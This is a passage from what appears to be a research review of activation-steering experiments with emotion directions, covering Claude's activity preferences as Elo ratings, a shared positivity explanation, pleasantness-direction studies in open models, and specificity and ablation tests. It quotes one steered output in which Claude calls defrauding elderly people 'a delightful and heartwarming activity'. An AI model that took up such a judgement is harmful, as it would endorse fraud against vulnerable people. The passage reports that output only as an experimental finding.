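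The same overlap may explain part of Eftekharizadeh's result. The shuffled-label directions are weighted sums of the same activation differences as the real ones. Nearly all the variation in those differences depends on which options the cues named. With at most seven options, the differences between options span at most six dimensions, so a shuffled-label direction probably still contains information about the cue. The success of shuffled-label directions shows that the effect isn't tied to one particular pair of options, but it doesn't show that the cue is irrelevant.

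Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models along directions for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. These directions had substantially larger effects than random directions, shuffled-label directions, and directions matched for how much they disturbed the models on unrelated text.

### Claude's preferences and general positivity

The best-known steering result for emotions concerns which activities Claude prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. They had Claude choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then steered the model with each of 35 emotion directions, taken from the set they had derived from Claude's stories. They applied the steering only to the words describing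 half of the activities and recomputed the ratings.

Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would have won half of its comparisons would win 77% of them with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across the 35 directions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the direction's score had predicted preferences without steering.

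Because directions added at the same strength had opposite effects, a general disturbance can't explain this result. General positivity can. Suppose each emotion direction is

$$v_e=p_e\,g+s_e$$

where $g$ is a shared direction for good versus bad, $p_e$ is how positive the emotion is, and $s_e$ is everything specific to it. Suppose also that Claude's preferences depend only on $g$. Steering with $v_e$ then changes them in proportion to $p_e$. Without steering, the score of an activity with activation $h$ is $p_e(h\cdot g)+h\cdot s_e$, so it predicts preferences best for strongly positive emotions and is most negatively correlated for strongly negative ones. The two measures would line up across the 35 directions, and the correlation could easily reach 0.85 even if $s_e$ had no effect on any choice.

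Sofroniew and colleagues found that the more pleasant Claude rates an emotion, the better that emotion's score predicts preferences, with a correlation of 0.76. They conclude that pleasantness explains much of the relationship between emotion scores and preferences.

Steering can also change how the model interprets an activity. At a strength of 0.3, steering with "blissful" led Claude to call defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the 212 points may therefore reflect a preference for a different activity from the one in the prompt.

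A direction for pleasantness alone can shift choices in other models. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) computed such a direction by averaging activations over passages about four pleasant states and subtracting the average over four unpleasant ones. They had each model visit two meaningless "zones" and steered it along this direction only while it processed the text about one of them. They then turned steering off and had the model choose a zone to continue in. More positive steering made five of seven open models more likely to choose the steered zone, even when the text was identical in every condition.

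Berg and Kaiser's controls included directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow, built by the same general procedure. These had smaller effects in the five models. Such directions are a useful addition to random ones because they carry a real meaning other than the one under test. They make it less likely that any meaningful direction would have shifted the choices, but they can't distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another.

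Testing whether a direction is specific to one emotion requires an outcome that differs between emotions of similar pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude complete the sentence "He feels" while steering with each of 12 directions. Each direction raised the probability of its own emotion word and lowered that of the others. Positivity alone can't produce this pattern, since "sad", "afraid", "guilty" and "angry" are all negative. When Claude completed "I feel" instead, the effects were less specific, and the "desperate" direction also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely.

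Removing an emotion's direction can also help test whether it represents that emotion or general negativity. *Centered Ablation* (2026) uses stories that imply happiness, sadness, anger or fear. It records how often removing one emotion's direction changes the model's most likely next token, both in stories about that emotion and in stories about the other three. If removing "afraid" changed that token much more often in the fear stories than in the sad and angry ones, general negativity would be a poor explanation, though the direction could still represent danger rather than fear.
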